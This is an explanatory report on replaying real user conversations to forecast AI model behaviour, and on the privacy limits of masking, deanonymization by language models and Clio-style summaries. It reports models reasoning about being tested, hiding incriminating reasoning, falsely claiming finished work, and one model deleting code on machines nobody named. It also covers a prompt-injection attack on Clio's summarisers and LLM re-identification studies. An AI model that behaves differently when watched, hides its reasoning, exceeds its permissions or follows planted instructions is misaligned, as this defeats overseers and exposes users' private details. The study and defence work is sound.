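A forecast can be wrong because the test setup differs from the live service, which Williams and colleagues call environment error, or because people talk to the new model differently from the old one, which they call prefix error. To separate the two, they ran GPT-5.4 once on prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2, as in an ordinary forecast, and once on prefixes from its own real conversations.

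The second run uses the right model and the right conversations, so any remaining gap from real use is environment error. The two runs share a model and a setup, so any gap between them is prefix error. The total error combines the two:

forecast/actual = (first run/second run) × (second run/actual)

For calculator hacking, the first run gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2. The largest prefix error in any category was a factor of about 2.5, so the second run can't have given more than about 4 per 100,000. The remaining gap, from 4 to 35, is environment error. Given conversations from the same period, the same model misused its browser at least eight times as often in the live service as in the test setup.

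Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict how people will use a new model. However, the two errors can partly cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either one is small.

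By July 2026, the environment was closer to the live service but still imperfect. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI now reduces the effect of these errors by comparing two replays. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, and GPT-5.5 both answered conversations that people had with GPT-5.5, so a fault in the setup that affects both models equally cancels out. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to produce more disallowed sexual content, in 0.07% of replies compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI made many comparisons using a loose statistical threshold, under which about one in ten would look significant even if nothing had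 changed, so some of the smaller findings may be noise.

Prefix error depends partly on when the conversations took place. In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week during a single model's time in service than they did from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the latest conversations might have been a better choice. Sheahan and Carroll ran the same method on WildChat and found that using conversations from a different service and period increased the error further.

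### Do models recognise a replayed conversation as a test?

Replay removes most of the cues that let a model recognize conventional tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer prefixes from its own conversations, then asked a separate copy to classify the transcripts. The copy labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

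Close agreement is to be expected for plain chat, because a real person's words make up much of both kinds of transcript and only the last reply is new. Comparing the model's reasoning as it composes that reply is a more demanding check. In 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that its alignment was being tested.

The researchers also counted a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will score, reward or monitor it, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. This occurred in 0.076% of replayed conversations, 0.12% of real ones and between 0.84% and 76.0% of samples in each group of conventional tests. Such reasoning can change test results. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. Over part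 of a training stage meant only to improve the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6%.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and calls online services, sometimes hundreds of times in one session, so a replay has to give the new model something to act on. Letting it act on live systems would be dangerous, because it might leak or delete the data the test is supposed to protect. Rebuilding every system exactly as it was is usually impractical. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model produce the tools' responses.

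They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn. The model simulating the tools could draw on four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gave the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
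- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to online services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as they went, so another judge might still spot differences. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026.

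OpenAI now uses these replays to compare models before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The close match that Williams and colleagues found in chat therefore doesn't carry over to newer models working with simulated tools. OpenAI notes that the 0.76% is an imperfect comparison because several models produced the original traffic. When it counted only tasks where neither model expressed suspicion of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes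 suspicion less likely to explain the whole improvement, but it doesn't rule out suspicion that Astra didn't write down.

Simulating tools also requires much more private data than replaying a chat does. It draws on the user's files, records from other people's sessions and a live connection to services that hold more information. OpenAI has tried simulating tools for its own employees' work. To do the same for customers, it would need to keep copies of their code or documents from the time of each conversation.

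### What one new reply leaves out

Replay stops after the new model's first reply. If the model asks the nurse whether she will be alone with children this week, a grader can give it credit for the question but can't tell how well it would have handled her answer. Her next logged message can't serve as that answer because she wrote it in response to a different reply.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This finding concerns overall rates, and some harms may still build up over a long conversation. Emotional reliance is a plausible example. Its rate in GPT-5.4 was three times the forecast. Prefix error can explain at most a factor of 2.5, so the test environment must have contributed too. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also tests its models in long conversations with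 simulated users that respond to what the model says. These users are deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist when they were recorded. If a new model can place phone calls, for example, its users will ask for things that nobody asked the previous model to do.

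Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The chance of seeing a failure with probability p at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 200,000 replies and a failure rate of 1 in 200,000, this is about 63%, so the developer would miss the failure more than a third of the time. A million replays would give only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million replies, but a service that sent 100 million replies a day would average ten such failures a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for this. They still regard adversarial testing as necessary, particularly for dangers that come with new abilities.

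Finally, the graders can miss misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the text. Several categories depend on the model's written reasoning; for instance, a fabricated fact counts only if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was false. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. If this continues, a falling rate of detected misbehaviour in replayed conversations could mean either that models are behaving better or that their misbehaviour is harder to see.

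### Whose conversations does OpenAI replay?

OpenAI replays only de-identified ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used for model improvement. De-identification includes removing identifiers linked to the user's account. The company also excludes Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history, and publishes only rates and statistical comparisons.

Williams and colleagues left out several other kinds of traffic too. They excluded conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't yet process them. Together, the exclusions probably change the sample in several ways:

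| Left out | What the sample probably has too little of |
|---|---|
| People who do not allow model improvement | Users who are careful about privacy |
| Temporary Chats | Subjects that people don't want in their history, such as health or sex |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work inside large organisations |
| API traffic | Other companies' products built on OpenAI's models |
| Codex | Long coding tasks |
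| File attachments | Questions about contracts, medical letters and spreadsheets |

The check after release doesn't reveal this bias, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the real conversations. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well replay predicts the model's behaviour in the conversations that remain. If people discuss suicidal thoughts mostly in Temporary Chats, the forecast for self-harm could be accurate for the sample but far too low for ChatGPT as a whole. Changes in privacy rules or settings could also alter the sample between releases, and a developer might mistake the effect for a change in the model.

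The nurse's choices would determine what an evaluator could learn from her. If she had used a Temporary Chat in March, her conversation about the ferry would not be in the test. The letter would also be missing if she had attached it in May instead of pasting it in. Otherwise, all three conversations are eligible. Removing the account identifiers unlinks the conversations, which protects her more than WildChat's hashed addresses would, but the details in the letter still fit only one person.

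Publishing only rates protects her from readers outside OpenAI, but the company still has to give the candidate model and the graders her messages nearly word for word, and employees may read some of them too. In its work on metagaming, OpenAI confirmed flagged cases in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled, which normally requires someone to look at the text. OpenAI publishes more detail about its employees' coding sessions. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra include short accounts of individual cases. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped running processes and deleted working copies of code on three virtual machines that the employee hadn't named.

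## Why does removing names fail to make a conversation anonymous?

A combination of ordinary details can identify a conversation's author even after names are removed. AI companies usually run logs through masking software before they replay them, train on them or show them to contractors. The software replaces names, phone numbers and similar details with labels, but it leaves most of the ordinary details in place.

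### How automatic masking works

Older tools for removing personal details rely mainly on fixed rules. Email addresses and card numbers have predictable forms, so a program can find them without interpreting the text. The WildChat team used Microsoft's Presidio, a tool of this kind. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) found that Presidio often misses details written in an unusual format.

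Newer tools use a language model, which can take the surrounding words into account. In April 2026, OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter for anyone to download, and the company uses a fine-tuned version itself. The filter detects eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For every token, it estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means the token isn't private, and the other 32 mark it as the beginning, middle or end of one of the eight kinds of detail, or as a complete detail. A second step chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, so an address can't end before it begins. Other software can then mask the marked passages.

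OpenAI (2026) reports in the filter's model card that the filter finds 98% of the private tokens in a standard set of synthetic documents. It does worse when there is little context. It found 86% of private tokens when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the detail, but only 58% when the detail appeared alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. On synthetic medical and legal questions, the filter found 80%, although fine-tuning on a tenth of the available examples raised this to 96%.

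Better training could fix many of these misses. The larger problem is that the eight kinds of detail the filter covers don't include jobs, illnesses or legal disputes. OpenAI designed the filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person, since logs without that context would be of little use. It warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

### The nurse's messages after masking

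The table shows a passage from each of the fictional nurse's conversations and what would probably remain of it if a filter applied OpenAI's definitions without mistakes.

| | What she wrote | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| March | ferrys off and my epilepsy tablets are on the mainland til thursday, can i halve the ones ive got left | ferrys off and my epilepsy tablets are on the mainland til thursday, can i halve the ones ive got left |
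| April | My tribunal is on 23 April. The school won't change my hours after my seizure. What should I bring? | My tribunal is on DATE. The school won't change my hours after my seizure. What should I bring? |
| May | As the only school nurse on Brannay, I would like to start at ten and make up the time in the afternoon. | As the only school nurse on ADDRESS, I would like to start at ten and make up the time in the afternoon. |

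The date and the island's name are gone, but her illness, her job and her dispute with the school remain. The letter still shows that the place has only one school nurse, and the word "on" suggests an island. A stranger with only the letter might not be able to work out which island it is, but her head teacher would recognize her at once.

Masking also doesn't stop a reader who has all three conversations from combining them. No filter can account for information that becomes public later. If the tribunal publishes its decision with her name, as tribunals in some countries do, a stranger could use the decision to find the conversations.

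Her writing style is another clue. Many people type in lower case without apostrophes, but a colleague who gets her texts might recognise the March conversation as hers. The careful letter in May reveals less of her style but more about her circumstances.

### Re-identification before language models

Facts that are common separately can be unique in combination. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population. AOL accidentally exposed people in this way when it released its users' search logs in 2006. The same year, Netflix published supposedly anonymous customer data for its Netflix Prize competition, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings could link a customer in the data to a public profile on the film site IMDb.

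*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) explains that earlier methods of identifying people required either data in neat tables or a lot of work by skilled investigators. Free text was safer because few people would spend hours trying to identify the author of one anonymous post. Language models can now do that work with little human effort. They can read a text, list the details that might identify someone, search the web and compare the candidates.

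### Identifying people from interviews

The best-known tests use interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 people (1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals) how they use AI at work.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to search the 125 scientists' interviews, and it found 24 that mentioned published work. Another model with web search then looked for the publications and rated seven matches as very high confidence. Li compared those seven interviews with the publications by hand and accepted six matches, which is 25% of the interviews that mentioned a publication and about 5% of all 125. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to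 a few people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 of the scientists' interviews a month later. It named 11 people and refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the interviews contradicted the named person's academic profile. Nobody could fully confirm the nine matches, since the data contain no true names to check them against.

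*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Because a model can find different candidates each time it searches, the study repeated promising searches up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 interviews, or 3.4%. Scientists were easier to identify than other workers, and only three of the 43 were creative professionals. The 43 matches are not confirmed identities, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

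Li told Anthropic about the first results the day after the company released the data. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw interviews published and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But participants may have expected more protection. In the general workforce interviews, the AI interviewer promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

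### Testing masking against known identities

To test how well masking works, researchers need to know who each masked person is. Wen and Li therefore created 822 synthetic interviews, each based on a real person who had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. A language model wrote the interviews from public facts about these people, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. When they mixed 50 of the synthetic interviews with 50 real ones, people could tell them apart only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

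Wen and Li then asked models to identify the interviewees, using 15 combinations of model and settings. The five best combinations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without web search, because they had learned enough about these people in training. An attacker can also tell which answers to trust, because the six strongest combinations were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence.

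To test masking, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person, and used Presidio to mask the remaining names of people, places and organisations. At least one of 12 attacking models still identified the right person in 85.3% of them. Kimi K3 reached that rate by itself, so the result does not depend on one of many attackers getting lucky. Masking lowered the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%. These percentages apply only to interviews that were identifiable before masking, which excludes the 316 of 822 in which no attacker had identified the person.

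Masking changed just 0.42% of the characters. It left in phrases like the nurse's "only school nurse", including ones that combined a job with a project and the years someone spent on it.

### Are ordinary chat users harder to find?

Most chatbot users don't have a list of publications or a web page about their career, so these results probably overstate the risk to an average user. The researchers say much the same. Lermen and colleagues identified 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing direct identifiers from summaries of their posts. But all 338 had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they may not have cared much about anonymity. Wen and Li warn that their figures are not an estimate for the general population.

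Some people with public careers are also hard to identify. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the models identified 51% of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors. A professor's institution, subject and publications usually fit only one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast.

The interviews also begin by asking people about their work, which ordinary chats don't. In the synthetic interviews, nearly half of the personal facts that came up appeared in the first answer. A question about removing a stain reveals almost nothing about the person asking, but requests for help with job applications, work emails and letters like the nurse's contain the same kind of facts as an interview. Li cites earlier research that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles written with ChatGPT's help.

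Removing account identifiers separates a person's conversations, which leaves an attacker with less text about each person, but a model can sometimes link the conversations again. When Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, their method found 45.1% of the true matches when set so that 99% of its answers were right. An older method found 0.1%. On the harder task of matching Reddit users across film forums, the new method found only 2.8%. In both tests, every account had a true match among the candidates, which makes the task easier than in real life. The nurse's three short conversations would probably be harder still to link unless someone reading them already suspected they came from one person.

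A lack of public information doesn't protect users from people who already know them. The head teacher knows about the nurse's job, her seizure and the tribunal without searching the web. If the head teacher had access to the masked logs, they would only need to find the conversation that matches these facts.

### Finding a known person's conversation in WildChat

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this second kind of attack on WildChat. They summarised each conversation, split the summary into facts, chose three at random and reworded them. The three facts stood for what an acquaintance might know. A search program then compared them with every masked conversation and picked the closest match.

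The attacking program picked the right conversation 97% of the time without masking and 82% of the time after masking with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service. It could recover an estimated 74% of the original information from the conversation it picked after masking, compared with 85% without. The three facts alone would have revealed 35%, so most of the information came from the masked text.

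Xin and colleagues took the three facts from the conversation itself, which favours the attacker. The head teacher knows a lot about the nurse, but might not know the few things she mentioned to a chatbot. The attacker in this test also knew that the conversation was in the collection. The experiment measured how easily someone who already has a name in mind could find the matching record, without identifying anyone by name.

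People disclose enough in WildChat to make such a search worthwhile. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran the Azure tool on 5,000 English conversations from different IP addresses, after the WildChat team had masked them. The tool found personal details in more than 70%. This figure overstates how many real people were exposed, because many of the names may belong to characters in stories and the tool sometimes mistakes computer code for a web address. But when the researchers checked the rarer kinds of detail, such as email and street addresses, almost all were correct, and many, including a passport number, belonged to real people.

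Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject that the tool isn't designed to detect, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Personal details also turned up in tasks that seem harmless. The tool found them in 48% of translation requests, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents. A company that tried to protect users by leaving out conversations about health and relationships would miss these details.

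### What Project Lily's reviewers can see

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors can see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI said that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported that this happens especially in shorter sessions, which is consistent with the filter's weaker results on text with little context.

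The reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. If the nurse's March conversation came with a note that the user is a school nurse on a small island and is preparing for a tribunal, the reviewer would learn almost as much as from all three conversations.

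OpenAI (2025) had said that removing account identifiers would keep training data from being linked to individuals. Memory summaries weaken that protection because they can give reviewers a description of one person's life without containing any account identifier. Replay may avoid the problem if the prefixes leave out these summaries, but the new model would then answer without information it would have in real use.

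A contractor in another country is much less likely than a neighbour to recognise the nurse, and has no obvious reason to look for her. But the nurse can't know who will read her messages. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that OpenAI had to tell European users that people may read their chats, whether or not the contractors could identify anyone, because the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data.

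Other companies besides OpenAI also have people review users' conversations. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may have access to some personal information. Logs can also reach outsiders through lawsuits. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a demand for 20 million conversations.

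### Rewriting the text

Stronger methods also change the text around the names. Xin and colleagues tried three on WildChat. The first finds people's statements about themselves and replaces them with vaguer ones. In the second, GPT-4o removes personal details and then paraphrases the whole text. In the third, GPT-4o goes through three rounds of trying to guess eight facts about the author, including age, occupation and location, and then rewriting the text so that the guesses no longer work.

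| Method | Right conversation found | Mix of topics preserved (1 = perfectly) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97% | 0.92 | 4.09 |
| Azure masking | 82% | 0.96 | 3.59 |
| Vaguer personal statements | 82% | 0.96 | 2.98 |
| Removal and paraphrase | 74% | 0.57 | 3.48 |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 65% | 0.92 | 3.51 |

Repeated guessing and rewriting gave the best protection, but the attacker still found the right conversation about two thirds of the time. The method also covers only the eight kinds of facts on its list. In the nurse's persona, it would probably blur her job and the island and remove the ferry, but leave the epilepsy and the tribunal, the two things she would least like her neighbours to read about, because the list doesn't include health or legal disputes.

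Paraphrasing gives every user GPT-4o's way of writing, so a simulator trained on the result would learn the polished style that training on logs is meant to avoid. The nurse's March message might become a tidy paragraph asking whether it is advisable to reduce the dose. The topic score fell from 0.92 to 0.57, which suggests that the rewriting also changed what many conversations appeared to be about. That would distort any estimate of how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

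Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find identifying passages, then deleted the passages it marked. This lowered the attackers' average success rate from 75.1%, with no further masking, to 35.1%. The deletions removed 2.64% of the characters, about six times as many as Presidio had changed. In the nurse's case, that small share of the text could easily include the mention of the ferry.

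### Replacing true details with false ones

False details can protect people while leaving a complete, natural conversation. Wen and Li had a language model replace facts in the 143 interviews with plausible false ones of the same kind. The attackers' average success rate fell to 34.2%, about the same as with deletion, although the replacements affected only 0.85% of the characters. At least one attacker still identified the person in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models treated a detail that didn't fit as a transcription error and kept the right name.

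A company would probably do worse than this at first, because Wen and Li gave the model a list of true facts about each person to look for. A company would have to compile such a list for every user, and those lists would be sensitive too.

Replacement is nonetheless the most promising of these methods for a persona. The nurse could become a classroom assistant in a mountain village where snow has closed the road. She still couldn't get to a pharmacy, so the conversation would test the same things. Her spelling and her hurry could stay the same. The developer could also take the new details from a group of similar conversations instead of inventing them.

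The developer can't change everything, because a persona has to keep the facts that determine the right answer, and those may be the most sensitive ones. If hay fever replaced epilepsy, halving the tablets would no longer be dangerous and the test would no longer serve its purpose. The changes also have to be consistent with one another. For example, a villager who has no road out until Thursday can't mention the afternoon ferry in her next message.

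Replay makes this harder because the prefix includes the old assistant's replies. If one of those replies told the nurse to call the ferry company, the developer would have to rewrite it too. The new model would then be answering a conversation that never took place. Its reply might still be a fair test of how it handles a medicine shortage, but it would be weaker evidence of how it would have answered the nurse.

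False details can also point to the wrong person. In Wen and Li's main experiment, models sometimes had the right name in their search results and still gave another answer. In 82% of those cases, they named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. If a classroom assistant with epilepsy does live in a mountain village, her neighbours might take the nurse's medical history and legal dispute for hers.

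## Are summaries of many conversations a safer source of personas?

A developer can base a persona on what many users have in common, so that it doesn't copy any one of them. Suppose 300 people have asked an assistant what to do when they can't collect a prescription. The persona might be an adult who takes medicine every day, has a few tablets left and can't get to a pharmacy until later in the week. The fictional nurse could be one of the 300, but neighbours who read the persona would have no reason to think of her.

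The developer needs a way to find the 300 conversations and describe them without passing on any one person's details. Anthropic built a system that does this, originally called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its Claude models.

### How Clio turns conversations into descriptions

In Clio, a system described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), Claude first reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is called a facet. Claude has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so this stage is meant to keep direct identifiers and the user's own words out of later stages. The nurse's March conversation might become "The user asked whether to reduce a dose of medicine because a new supply was delayed."

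Clio then converts the facets into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings into clusters, which can number in the thousands. From this point on, the system describes clusters, which is meant to prevent any single conversation from getting its own description.

Some clusters are still very small, so Clio drops those with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well because one person might have 50 conversations about the same divorce. According to a video about Clio that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the goal is for every cluster to represent at least 1,000 users.

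For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of its facets, and some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. It is told again to leave out private information. This step should filter out details that slipped into a few facets but aren't typical of the group.

Finally, another model rates each description from 1 (could identify a person or small group) to 5 (nothing identifying), and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2. This is meant to catch identifying details that the earlier stages missed.

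Tamkin and colleagues applied the same rating to 5,000 Claude conversations at different stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the facets and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, but the researchers created the unsafe examples by adding invented private details, such as names and addresses, to safe descriptions. The test is therefore better evidence that the model detects obvious identifiers than that it detects identifying combinations of ordinary facts, such as being the only school nurse on an island.

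Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, so Tamkin and colleagues use several imperfect layers of protection in case one fails. Anthropic turns some of these layers off when it uses Clio to look for misuse, keeping small clusters, skipping the final check and letting a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. These results would probably be the most useful to a safety evaluator who wanted personas of malicious users, but they are also the least protected.

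### How an attacker can fill a cluster

A minimum cluster size protects people only if the other members of the cluster are real, unconnected users. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, and an attacker adds 49 that closely resemble the one they are looking for. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio describes it; otherwise, Clio drops it. When the cluster appears, the attacker can be fairly sure that it contains the target's conversation and that anything unfamiliar in the description came from that conversation.

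The added conversations can also contain instructions for the models that summarise them, a technique called prompt injection. These instructions tell the models to include the details that Clio is supposed to leave out.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tried this on their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They invented 100 medical chats and hid each in turn among 1,000 WildChat conversations. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and had to work out which of 47 diseases the chat mentioned. The attacker could decline to answer if the published descriptions didn't reveal the disease.

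With Alibaba's Qwen models running the copy, the attacker named a disease in 65% of cases and was right 98.4% of the time. This is the paper's headline result, but Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease in only 17% of cases but was right every time. Guessing from the age, sex and symptom would have been right for only 23.5% of those patients.

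The attack also becomes less effective as the number of conversations grows, because the planted ones are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's:

| Models running the copy | WildChat conversations | Symptoms known | Cases in which the attacker named a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
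| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

Anthropic's published studies have used between about 250,000 and 2.3 million conversations, so the success rate there would probably be even lower. But both answers in the last row were correct, and a low success rate doesn't protect the people whose information the attack gets right.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the automated privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had correctly extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top score of 5. The rating model's explanations were that the descriptions had no names or places, that age and sex are common information, and that the symptoms were generic. The attack was less successful against Urania, a similar system with formal privacy guarantees.

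The attack was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the copy required only a minimum number of conversations, whereas Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts. A real attacker would need dozens of accounts, or nearly 1,000 if Anthropic meets the goal in the video.

This attack could target someone like the nurse. A colleague who saw her seizure knows her age, her sex and one symptom, and might want to know the diagnosis. The colleague would need access only to the published descriptions and the same chatbot, not to the logs.

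### Anthropic's reply and the August 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. The company said it was looking into restricting access to Clio and improving the filters for sensitive content in facets and cluster descriptions.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used the system to study Claude conversations. Anthropic published the resulting cluster descriptions and commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London.

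The published account of the audit is Anthropic's own, in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The Imperial team received the cluster descriptions, a list of the risks Anthropic wanted to rule out, and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They had two weeks to identify users or cause any of the listed harms, but did neither. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because its description repeated distinctive wording from the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since the link didn't identify a particular person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

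Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions, so they couldn't plant conversations in the data Clio processed. The audit is good evidence that those descriptions don't identify people to a reader, but it can't show what would have happened if someone had planted conversations.

In its appendix, Anthropic calls planted conversations possible but impractical. An attacker would have to plant them without knowing the researchers' question or the sample's dates, which Anthropic publishes only afterwards. The conversations would then have to be picked in the random sample, form a tight cluster, and get past the automated check and the staff who read every description.

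Sampling is probably the biggest obstacle for the attacker. If Anthropic picked one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

The two sides disagree mainly about who the attacker might be. Anthropic considers an outsider who hears about a study after it ends. Annamalai and colleagues consider a researcher who helped design the study, or that researcher's acquaintances, who would know the question and might know roughly when the sample would be taken. They also cite reports that malicious actors already send Claude very large numbers of conversations, and they think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one today.

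A company making personas can avoid much of this. It can use conversations recorded before anyone outside knew about the project, so outsiders had no chance to plant any. It also needs perhaps a few dozen personas rather than thousands of cluster descriptions, so staff can check each one carefully. They would have to look not only for names but also for combinations of facts that could identify someone, which the automated check missed.

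### What a persona loses

Clio removes a user's wording early. One WildChat user asked, "How I can make a father in Mineraft custom npc mod?" The facet still mentions a father character and Minecraft, but the smallest cluster containing the conversation is called "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". A persona written from that name would leave out the father, Minecraft and the misspelling. Another user asked why their crew in an online game would want to play ranked matches when the top crews were online, and told the assistant not to give a generic answer about "sKiLl ImPrOvEmEnT". The mocking capitals show which bad answer the user expects, but the cluster is only about strategies and rankings in competitive games.

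A simulator given such a persona would fill the gaps with its own style, which tends toward polite, complete sentences. A developer can use Clio to recover some of the users' style. Facets can cover how users phrase their requests, and ordinary software can measure the number or length of messages. If many people in the cluster write short messages in lower case, the persona could include that detail.

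Adding real messages as examples would bring back more of the style, but also the privacy problem. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested descriptions that quote users. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in about 60% of them, and grouped the conversations into clusters by topic. The quotations revealed a planted detail in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted details leaked, because each description quoted just a few conversations.

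Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and masked the remaining descriptions, after which nothing leaked. This result was almost guaranteed, because the masking rules included patterns for the planted details. The protection also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

Rare needs disappear for the same reason that small clusters do. If a problem comes up in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of a million will contain about 100 examples, too few to meet a minimum of 1,000 users. Clio might still put those conversations into a larger cluster, but the description would probably not mention what was unusual about them. The nurse's March conversation could end up among general questions about medicine, with no mention of the ferry. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious.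 This may not matter much for ordinary product testing, but safety evaluators are often looking for these cases.

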